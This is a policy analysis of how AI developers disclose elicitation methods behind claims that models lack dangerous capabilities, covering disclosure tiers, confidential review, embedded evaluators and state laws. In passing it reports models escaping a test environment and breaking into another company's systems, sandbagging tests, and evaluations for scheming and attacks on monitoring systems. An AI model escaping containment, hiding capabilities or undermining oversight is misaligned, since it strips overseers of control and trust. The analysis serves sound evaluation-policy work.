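Readers rarely learn which of these reasons applies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* could only suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details because the details would help attackers or have commercial value. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cites both information hazards and commercial sensitivity as reasons to be careful about what the company publishes. The researchers who graded the framework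 asked for criteria, set in advance, for what the company would redact. Without such criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that cites a safety risk is actually protecting a trade secret.

### The case for openness

Keeping methods secret also hides mistakes. If a tester forgets to give the model a command line, an outsider can point that out only if the tester disclosed which tools the model had. Secrecy can hide dishonesty too. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Merck, which obscured worrying data about its new drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

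Accurate information about what models can do may reduce risk even if it speeds up AI development a little. Companies decide how heavily to guard a model's weights, and governments decide what to regulate, partly based on what they think current models can do. If weak tests lead them to underestimate the models, they will probably guard and regulate too little. People who build models learn a lot about what the models can do from daily use, so they learn less from publication than everyone else does. Helping rivals is therefore less of a concern, at least for general information such as how much a kind of scaffold improves results.

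Withholding a technique can also make a later jump in capability more sudden. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when it reasoned step by step. Everyone who had judged the model without that technique had underrated it. If a developer discovers a similar technique and withholds it, outsiders will keep underrating its models until somebody else finds it, and many people may then gain the ability at once. Earlier publication would spread the change over a longer period, while models are weaker and mistakes do less harm.

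These arguments are strongest for techniques that many people could find and use. They are weaker for biological weapons, where a single competent reader could do enormous harm and the public gains little from seeing an exact prompt. But they apply fully to basic methods. If a developer is withholding only a plain prompt and a standard scaffold, the secrecy doesn't hinder attackers, but it keeps readers from learning that the test was weak, which is the most important fact about it.

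### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biology evaluation by who should see them. The Forum, whose members include most of the large developers, drew up the tiers after discussions with experts and published them on March 18, 2025. Its *Publications* page, which runs to July 2026, lists no revision.

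| Tier | Who may see the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full descriptions of threats, detailed methods and analysis, "model enhancements" |
| Private | The developer and, for some items, its evaluators or government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

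As a compromise, the Forum placed "model enhancements", its term for elicitation techniques such as scaffolding and fine-tuning, in the middle tier. It reports in a footnote that many experts wanted these details to be public, but that there was not enough consensus. By default, the Forum widens access to information only when there is high confidence that doing so is harmless, so serious disagreement was likely to keep these details from the public. The Forum suggests that developers could instead publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools.

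Under the tiers, a trusted researcher may learn that the developer fine-tuned the model, but the data used to make it better at a biology benchmark belongs in the private tier. In the experiments on password-locked models, the quality of the training examples mattered more than their number. Without the data, the researcher could not judge what may be the strongest part of the elicitation.

The middle tier protects against misuse better than it protects trade secrets, because it includes rival developers. Frontier Model Forum members already exchange some sensitive information, and the *FMF Information Sharing* page lists "capabilities of concern", such as abilities relevant to weapons or cyberattacks, among the subjects they cover. But a company willing to tell rivals about a dangerous ability may still not want to give them its best scaffold.

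In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED) advises evaluators to be as open as possible and to decide deliberately what to withhold. At a minimum, they should explain what the test is for, how it works, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold hazardous data sets, insights from adversarial testing that would help attackers, and test questions that could leak into training data. ISED also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

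ISED wants evaluators to report their prompts, among other settings, whereas the Forum would usually share prompts only within trusted networks. The two approaches might still lead to similar reports, because ISED tells evaluators to leave anything that could assist misuse out of public reports, and a cautious developer could apply that exception to almost any elicitation method. The exception suits jailbreaks best, since an attacker can use them directly on the commercial product. A prompt written for a model without refusal training is less useful to an attacker, who would still have to get past the product's safeguards.

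### Whether a null result calls for more openness

The Forum reports that some experts want developers to be more open in every category when an inability claim supports a safety case. These experts reason that the details can do less harm because tests have indicated that the dangerous ability is absent, and that outsiders need the details to review the claim. By contrast, the Forum accepts that if a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

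Outsiders need more detail to judge a failure than a success, because a success is often convincing even when its method is withheld. But a method that failed may still be dangerous to publish. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. Suppose AISI had tested Sol first and published its scaffold because it had failed. If AISI used the same scaffold for all three models, anyone who later gained access to either Astra model without its safeguards would have had a working tool for breaking into networks.

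An elicitation method can be useful to an attacker even if it doesn't bring a model up to the danger threshold. If a scaffold raises the share of spreadsheets a model opens from 5% to 30%, and the developer considers 50% dangerous, the developer can report that the model is below the threshold. The scaffold would still help someone break into spreadsheets.

Another problem with the rule is that it assumes the null result is correct. If the test missed the ability, readers can use the published method to work out what the testers should have done. Once they notice that the model was tested without a command line, a researcher can warn the developer, but an attacker can add one. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the warning may arrive in time for the developer to add safeguards. For a model whose weights will be public, the developer could publish the method some weeks before the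 weights, when attackers can't yet run the model.

Some parts of an elicitation method carry over to other models more easily than others. A scaffold can often run a stronger model with few changes, and good training examples can improve any model an attacker can fine-tune. Knowing the number of attempts and the token limit helps an attacker very little. A developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous capability could therefore always publish these limits and the general types of method used, and share the reusable code and data only with trusted reviewers.

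If a developer decides whether to publish a method based on the test's result, readers can also infer the result from whether the method is missing. Suppose 30 of 100 tests find the dangerous ability, and the developer publishes the methods only for the other 70. Readers can then tell that every test with a missing method found the ability. If the developer also withheld half of the 70 methods at random, only 30 of the 65 missing methods (46%) would come from tests that found it. This would better hide which tests found the ability, but readers would lose half the methods they were supposed to see.

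If a developer decides what to withhold based on a test's result, the redactions can reveal that result. Often this is harmless because the developer announces that the model is dangerous anyway, but it matters when the result is itself sensitive, as with an unpatched weakness. The Forum advises against naming a tested model if the results reveal a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. But if a report names five of a company's six current models, a reader can guess that the sixth has the problem. Setting redaction criteria in advance wouldn't prevent this if the criteria depended on the result. A developer can prevent it by publishing the same kinds of details after every test.

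A company could also avoid the rule by writing "We found no evidence of the ability" instead of claiming that the model lacks it. The company might still cite that finding as a reason for lighter safeguards. The rule would be harder to avoid if it applied whenever a developer used a null result to justify taking fewer precautions.

### What readers can infer from silence

A developer with strong elicitation methods has a reason to publish them. Suppose nine developers have detection rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and each knows its own. If all of them stay silent, readers will assume each has the average rate of 50%, so the four above that level gain by disclosing. The average of the remaining five is 30%, so those at 40% and 50% then gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and readers can then treat silence as evidence of weak testing.

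Economists call this process unravelling, and it depends on disclosure doing developers no harm. Suppose disclosure would help competitors or attackers, and so harm each developer as much as losing 20 points would. The process then stops with the five weakest developers silent. Readers should assume that each has a detection rate of 30%, which is too low for the developer at 50% and too high for the one at 10%.

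Safety concerns make silence about methods even harder to interpret, because any tester can claim to have them. Suppose half of all testers use the strong procedure from the earlier arithmetic, with a detection rate of 90%, and half use the weak one, with a rate of 20%. All the weak testers withhold their methods and say they are worried about misuse. 60% of the strong testers do the same, out of sincere concern. Three in eight silent testers are then strong. If a reader initially thought there was a 30% chance that a model had the ability, a failed test by a silent tester should lower her estimate to about 19%. That is slightly above the 16% she would reach if silence carried no information about the procedure, and well below the 26% she would reach if only weak testers stayed silent.

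People tend to be too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants played a simple game where senders could reveal private information to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they accurately predicted how receivers would react. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what had been withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of model reports get almost no such feedback, because developers seldom reveal later how good a withheld method was.

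Silence about a whole test is ambiguous in another way. In Ding's mathematical model, a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous ability decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is making progress, and the rival may speed up. The laboratory warns if

k ≤ b − Kx,

where k is the cost of preparing the warning, b is the benefit to the laboratory of giving it, K is the laboratory's loss if the rival speeds up, and x is the chance that the rival does. K is larger for a laboratory with an advanced project, which has a more valuable lead to lose.

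Suppose b is 2, x is one half, and k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A less advanced laboratory, with a K of 1, will give a warning 15% of the time, and an advanced one, with a K of 3, 5% of the time. Even if 60% of the laboratories that hold such proof are advanced, only a third of the warnings will come from them. These numbers are invented, and Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule. But the model gives a reason not to assume from a leading developer's silence that it found nothing.

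### Hours and money

A developer that keeps its method secret can still publish how much work went into it. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' sample passages, the imaginary developer reports that a core team of six full-time researchers worked for eight weeks, with 120 hours of help from outside specialists in adversarial prompting and 40 hours from subject experts. At 40 hours a week for each researcher, the total is 2,080 hours. The burglar they were meant to imitate works full-time for three weeks, or 120 hours, so the reader can see that the testers put in about 17 times as much work.

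A total number of hours can mislead if it covers many tests. If the 2,080 hours went into twelve evaluations, the average was about 173 hours each, and the evaluation that matters may have got far fewer. Time spent repairing broken software counts towards the total without making the elicitation stronger. Hours also don't show whether the testers tried the right thing. AISI's investigators missed one model's hidden ability despite spending 80 working hours on the training stage of the sandbagging contest.

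Spending figures have a similar weakness, and a developer may also pay much less for computing than an attacker would as a customer. A figure of $10,000 is hard to compare with an attacker's budget unless the developer states whether it used internal costs or public prices and whether it included salaries.

An effort statement is much more useful if it also shows how the score changed during testing. A developer could report how much the score rose in the first 100 hours and in the last 100. Readers could then tell whether the testers had nearly exhausted their approach, without learning what the approach was. A detection rate measured on password-locked models would be even more useful.

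### Types of method

Naming the types of method used lets readers rule out some causes of failure. If a developer reports that it gave the model a command line and fine-tuned it on solved examples, readers know the model didn't fail for lack of either. Naming standard techniques reveals little to attackers, who could read about them elsewhere.

But each name covers good and bad versions of a technique. Two prompting methods, for example, got very different results on the same circuit-broken model. One more level of detail would often be enough. A developer could disclose that it fine-tuned the model on 300 solutions professional virologists wrote to problems closely related to the test, without publishing them.

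A count of techniques can overstate their variety. The imaginary developer in McCaslin and colleagues' sample used 47 jailbreaking techniques, which could be 47 separate ideas or five ideas with slightly different wording. The reader would learn more from a short list of the main approaches and any obvious ones that the testers didn't try. Naming an untested approach could point attackers towards it, so a developer might reasonably leave out one that its customers could use at once. It has less reason to hide that it skipped fine-tuning if nobody else can fine-tune the model.

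### Resource ceilings

Limits on tokens, time and attempts are probably the safest details to publish with a null result, and they can determine how much that result shows. If a developer reported that its model failed AISI's "The Last Ones" with a limit of 10 million tokens, informed readers would know that the model was very unlikely to succeed. If the developer kept the limit secret, the same failure might look reassuring.

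Limits are more sensitive after a model succeeds, because they indicate what resources an attack would require. Competitors can also learn something from them about how efficiently a model works. Neither concern matters much when the model failed.

A token limit can seem more generous than it is when a developer describes it relative to its own practice. In the sample wording, the imaginary developer allows 16,384 tokens per answer, "double our standard deployment limit". Readers can judge the limit from the absolute number, which may be plenty for a question about a laboratory protocol but would be tiny for a long hacking task.

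Failed runs often stop well before they use up the budget, so the developer should also publish how much a typical run used and what share of runs reached the limit.

### Redacted examples

A sample question can show readers details that a general description leaves out. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but too generally for readers to tell whether they tested factual knowledge or planning. The analysts who compared the three model reports suggest publishing an example with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study. They add that publishing one question is much less likely to spoil a test than publishing the whole set.

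Developers could treat their prompts the same way. A redacted prompt would show whether the tester explained the task, asked the model to check its work and warned it against stopping early. A redacted transcript of a failed run would show whether the model got stuck on the science or on a broken file. This would restore some of the information readers need to tell a limit of the model from a fault in the set-up.

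The main danger is that a developer will be tempted to show its best prompt and the model's most convincing failure. Choosing examples at random would help, though a small sample can still miss a problem. If one prompt in ten is faulty, five random prompts have only a 41% chance of including a faulty one (1 − 0.9⁵). Redaction can also remove the detail the result depends on, such as a hint that makes a question easy.

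*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that when outside evaluators write a report, they could keep editorial control while the developer has a limited time to correct errors and request redactions. This would make it harder for the developer to remove an embarrassing weakness by calling it sensitive.

When even a redacted example would be too dangerous to publish, ISED recommends invented examples, along with an account of how the evaluators built and checked the data set. An invented question can show the format and style, but readers have to trust that it is as hard as the real ones.

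For material that isn't hazardous, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024) recommends publishing some of the prompts or data and withholding the rest. ISED, which is more cautious, concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to protect it, because a developer can use published questions to generate many similar ones for training.

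### Delayed release

A developer can also publish the full method later. The Forum suggests this for specific vulnerabilities, which developers might share more widely once they have fixed them or after a set period, such as 12 months. Readers could then see almost everything that was withheld, including the exact prompts and code. Testers might also be more careful if they expect others to scrutinize their methods later.

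The economics of disclosure offers some support for delaying publication. In slides on Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model of corporate disclosure, Zhu points out that the cost of revealing information may fall over time, and that firms will disclose more when it does. In the example of the nine developers, if the cost fell from 20 points to 10, two of the five silent developers would find it worthwhile to publish.

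However, methods published after a delay may come too late to inform a safety decision. METR published its summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI released two stronger models before the end of November. If OpenAI had promised to publish its elicitation methods for Sol after 12 months, outsiders could have used them to learn how good its testing had been, but not to decide whether Sol was safe to release.

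A fixed delay before publication also suits elicitation methods less well than software vulnerabilities. The description of a vulnerability is much less useful to attackers once the flaw is patched, but there is no equivalent fix for an elicitation method. A scaffold that failed on this year's model may succeed on one that anyone can download next year, so the delay could end just as suitable models become widely available. Before publishing, the developer should test the old method on the best models then available to the public and withhold any part that now works.

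Delaying publication also gives a company time to edit its record of the method. To prevent this, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the full method on the day it claims the model lacks the capability, as Anthropic did with details of unpatched software flaws. Until the method is published, though, readers can't tell whether the hashed document describes months of work or a single prompt.

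## Having withheld methods checked in confidence

A published hash stops a company from editing its record of a method, but an outsider who agrees to keep the details secret can read the record and judge the method. The Frontier Model Forum's trusted-network tier would let such people see most of the details. The outsider can tell the public how good the method was without revealing it. How much this supports a claim that the model lacks a capability depends on whether the outsider only read the method, reran it, or tried to find a better one.

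### Reading, rerunning and trying to do better

The reader in the earlier example thought a developer's secret procedure was equally likely to have a detection rate of 90% or 20%, so one test that found nothing lowered her estimate that the model had the capability from 30% to 16%. If an outsider who is never wrong then reads the method and attests that it was thorough, the reader's estimate drops to 4%. If the outsider instead approves 90% of strong procedures but also 30% of weak ones, it drops only to about 11%.

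An attestation is more useful if it specifies what the outsider saw. Someone could write "We reviewed the testing and have no concerns" after a month with the transcripts or an hour with some slides. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) gave more detail. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR publicly summarized Anthropic's argument and the redactions, then assessed the evidence and the reasoning separately. It found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

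A reviewer who only reads the method can catch mistakes that are visible on paper, such as a tiny token limit on a long hacking task. An outsider who reruns it, using the developer's prompts and scaffold on the same model, can check whether the score matches. This can expose an invented result, a copying error or an unlucky run. If the model fails again, the reader's estimate that it has the capability falls from 16% to 12%, provided the two runs are independent. If the same faulty scaffold would spoil both runs, the estimate stays at 16%. Rerunning also requires the developer to keep the tested version available, which is why *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends stable access to a model even after an update replaces it.

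An outsider who tries to do better than the developer starts from its own ideas. OpenAI describes some of its external testing this way, with outside teams that "apply their own methods" to assess a capability. Suppose an outsider's approach would find 60% of the abilities that the developer's missed. If the outsider also fails, the reader's estimate that the model has the capability falls from 16% to about 7%. If the outsider thinks much as the developer does and would find only 20% of them, the estimate falls to 13%. If the outsider elicits the capability and the result passes the usual checks, the claim that the model lacks it is false.

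Only an independent attempt can expose elicitation methods that the developer never thought of. Those methods don't appear in the confidential record, so a rerun leaves them out too. A knowledgeable reviewer might notice that the model had no command line, but somebody has to run the test with one to find out whether it matters. In its own testing, METR got a score of 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, where Anthropic got 0.21. A reviewer who reran Anthropic's set-up would presumably have got about 0.21 and confirmed Anthropic's score.

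An outsider who reads the developer's method first may adopt its assumptions, but without ever reading it, they may spend weeks repeating what the developer has already done. It would make sense for the outsider to try independently, then read the method, then work on whatever neither side has tried. If the outsider finds nothing, readers need to know how the outsider elicited the model, or they will have the same problem with this null result as with the developer's.

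### How much access an evaluator needs

The methods an outsider can try depend on how much access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access*, by Charnock and colleagues, proposes three levels. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access is complete and includes custom fine-tuning.

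| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

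A developer can make black-box access more useful by providing a version of the model that doesn't refuse and by switching off its filters. An evaluator can then try prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts, and use the model's written reasoning to tell a refusal from a real failure. That may be enough for a claim about amateurs who use a commercial service, but not for one about someone who steals the weights, because a thief could fine-tune the model and the evaluator can't. In the experiments on password-locked models, fine-tuning sometimes recovered abilities that good prompting had left hidden, so an AL1 evaluator could wrongly agree with the developer that a model lacks a capability.

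Information about the developer's own tests also helps, because an evaluator who knows how the developer tested the model, and whether it used fine-tuned variants, can interpret the published score and look for gaps. The third part of access is time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas some assessments last more than 20 business days. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR's view that higher scores were possible "with more elicitation effort". An evaluator can rerun a benchmark in a week, but would hardly have time to build a new scaffold, find good training examples, fine-tune the model and fix whatever breaks.

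Developers have reasons to be careful with AL3. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can learn how to get around its safeguards, and one who sees next-word probabilities may be able to work out details of its architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and interfaces that let evaluators run white-box tools without copying the weights. More elaborate cryptographic methods exist but are not yet efficient enough for companies to rely on at scale.

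### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, evaluators began to work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* dates the first such assessment to March, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

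After that incident, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team such access. Anthropic shows the evaluators material it considers too sensitive to publish, and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks and company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

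OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. The table draws on the terms the assessors published and those quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
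| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including what OpenAI's own tests missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access, and can run elicitation experiments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with no published results on internal-only models |

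None of the four is assigned to check a claim that a model lacks a weapons or hacking capability. OpenAI chose to start with alignment and safeguards. METR's assignment comes closest to an independent attempt, because METR can look for failures with its own methods, while Transluce's resembles a review of someone else's tests. OpenAI could use the same arrangements to have outsiders check a claim like the one that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical, but it would have to give them that task, the right model and enough time.

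OpenAI's rights to redact are broad. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be removed, which could easily include a prompt or a scaffold. Apollo's terms forbid redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles listed in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

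In return, the assessors can describe these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An assessor checking an inability claim could likewise report that it found no sign of the capability, but that the developer had refused its request to fine-tune the model. Readers would know not to treat the result as an upper bound on what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

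A more serious restriction in Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. If an evaluator with such terms elicited a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, it couldn't tell the public.

Critics think OpenAI promised more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees, she said, "help you find your blind spots." This is especially true of elicitation, because an engineer may mention over lunch that a test used an old scaffold, a detail nobody would think to put in a methods document. OpenAI replied that there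 are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. By December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) was reporting that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

### How METR corrected Anthropic's August report

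Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an outsider can correct just by reading. The report covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research, and in it Anthropic told the public that AI was making its own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This resembles an inability claim because it puts the models' effect below a stated level. Anthropic also gave METR a private version with extensive additional data.

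*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

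The public wording was consistent with a central estimate just under two, but it left out how close to two the estimate was. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR later used benchmark scores to estimate the figure at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If an estimate of 1.97 were about as uncertain, the chance that the true figure exceeded two would be roughly 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but it would still be higher than "not yet" suggests.

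In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That second judgment changed what readers should believe about the margin, and METR could make it only because it had seen the private version of the report.

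METR had criticised an earlier report more bluntly. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. After reading additional private material, METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so the conclusion could still be true. When elicitation methods are withheld, this is often the most useful judgement a reviewer can give, because it warns readers not to rely on a null result but does not claim that the model is dangerous.

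But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its November findings, so readers couldn't check it. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could accelerate other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and the public can't find out whether one would.

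Earlier reviews left less hidden. In METR's spring pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic made no redactions. Still, a right to veto does damage even when a company doesn't use it. If a company blocks three critical reviews out of ten, the public sees seven favourable reviews that contain nothing false.

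### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should aim to do more than confirm or reject what companies claim. Cotra considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify cleanly, and thinks outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator's honesty, but not its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

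She gives three benefits. Companies could learn from each other in enough detail to try the same thing, which they can rarely do in private because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help set standards. The public could also evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and a company can choose the friendly evaluator.

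The last benefit applies directly to inability claims. A reader can do much more with "the developer fine-tuned on 300 expert solutions, the score rose by two points in the last 100 hours, and we tried two other scaffolds without improvement" than with "an independent expert found the elicitation adequate". The first benefit is harder to apply to elicitation. Companies that copy each other's ways of monitoring AI agents all become safer, but copying elicitation methods may also make their products more capable, and attackers may use the same methods to get more out of the models they have.

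Cotra admits that METR has not fully met her standard. Its report on the Hugging Face incident has an appendix on methodology, but METR "did not share our prompts (and certainly not our code)". She cites limited capacity and the need to negotiate redactions. She believes a careful reader can still interpret the report about as well as she can.

That is fair for what METR found, since it could show the evidence, but less convincing for what it looked for and didn't find. The investigators relied on AI agents to search a huge number of records, and the missing prompts presumably include the instructions for that search. A poor instruction could have made the agents overlook a whole kind of misbehaviour. METR's null results therefore have the same weakness as a developer's, although METR has less reason to want them.

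### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, covers elicitation in the most detail. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art, minimises under-elicitation and matches what relevant misusers could do. Signatories must describe how they elicited the model in a report to the EU's AI Office, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. So few samples can easily miss a faulty prompt, but they are more than the public gets. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to address systemic risk, and can leave out anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

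*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the Code's requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. The Code allows exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. It also specifies "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's best-practice standard, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. That is their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. If they are right, a company could meet the best-practice standard with an evaluator who could not fine-tune the model.

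California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law sets no standard for elicitation, so a developer could comply by naming an evaluator without describing what it did. Developers can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions after an accident.

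The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and that detail would have to include the prompts and the scaffold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that moved it towards California's approach.

Illinois's SB 315, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments*, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with its safety framework requirements. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and the company's own framework require. If the framework promises only "appropriate elicitation", a company that tried a single prompt might pass. At the federal level, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,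 pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Why the public still has to trust the evaluator

A confidential check requires readers to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. This is usually an improvement, because the evaluator doesn't sell the model, but evaluators can depend on developers in other ways. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The paper quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

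METR's reviews are evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, since a captive evaluator would be unlikely to write that Anthropic's February report failed to support its conclusion. The criticism about authority is stronger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, and Anthropic could stop inviting METR. Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI took payment for its work, apart from free computing, but both need the companies' goodwill to be let in again.

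The size of the review team also limits what it can check. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours, about half of what McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical developer spent on elicitation alone. A team that small can read a company's methods and find errors in its reasoning, but it would struggle to outdo the company's own elicitation in biology, hacking and AI research at once. A state could assign far more people to any one of those fields.

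Reviewers also need expertise in the capability being tested. People who are good at measuring how AI speeds up programming may not know whether a virology prompt left out a detail the protocol needs to work. They may see everything a developer did and still have no better idea than the developer of what else to try. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said more generally that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

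Using several evaluators helps only if they would miss different things. If two teams each have a 60% chance of finding an ability the developer missed, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. That chance may be little better than 60% if the teams trained in the same place, use the same scaffolds and know the same people. Developers that want a convincing check should therefore include at least one team from outside the small community that does most of this work, and let it choose its own methods.
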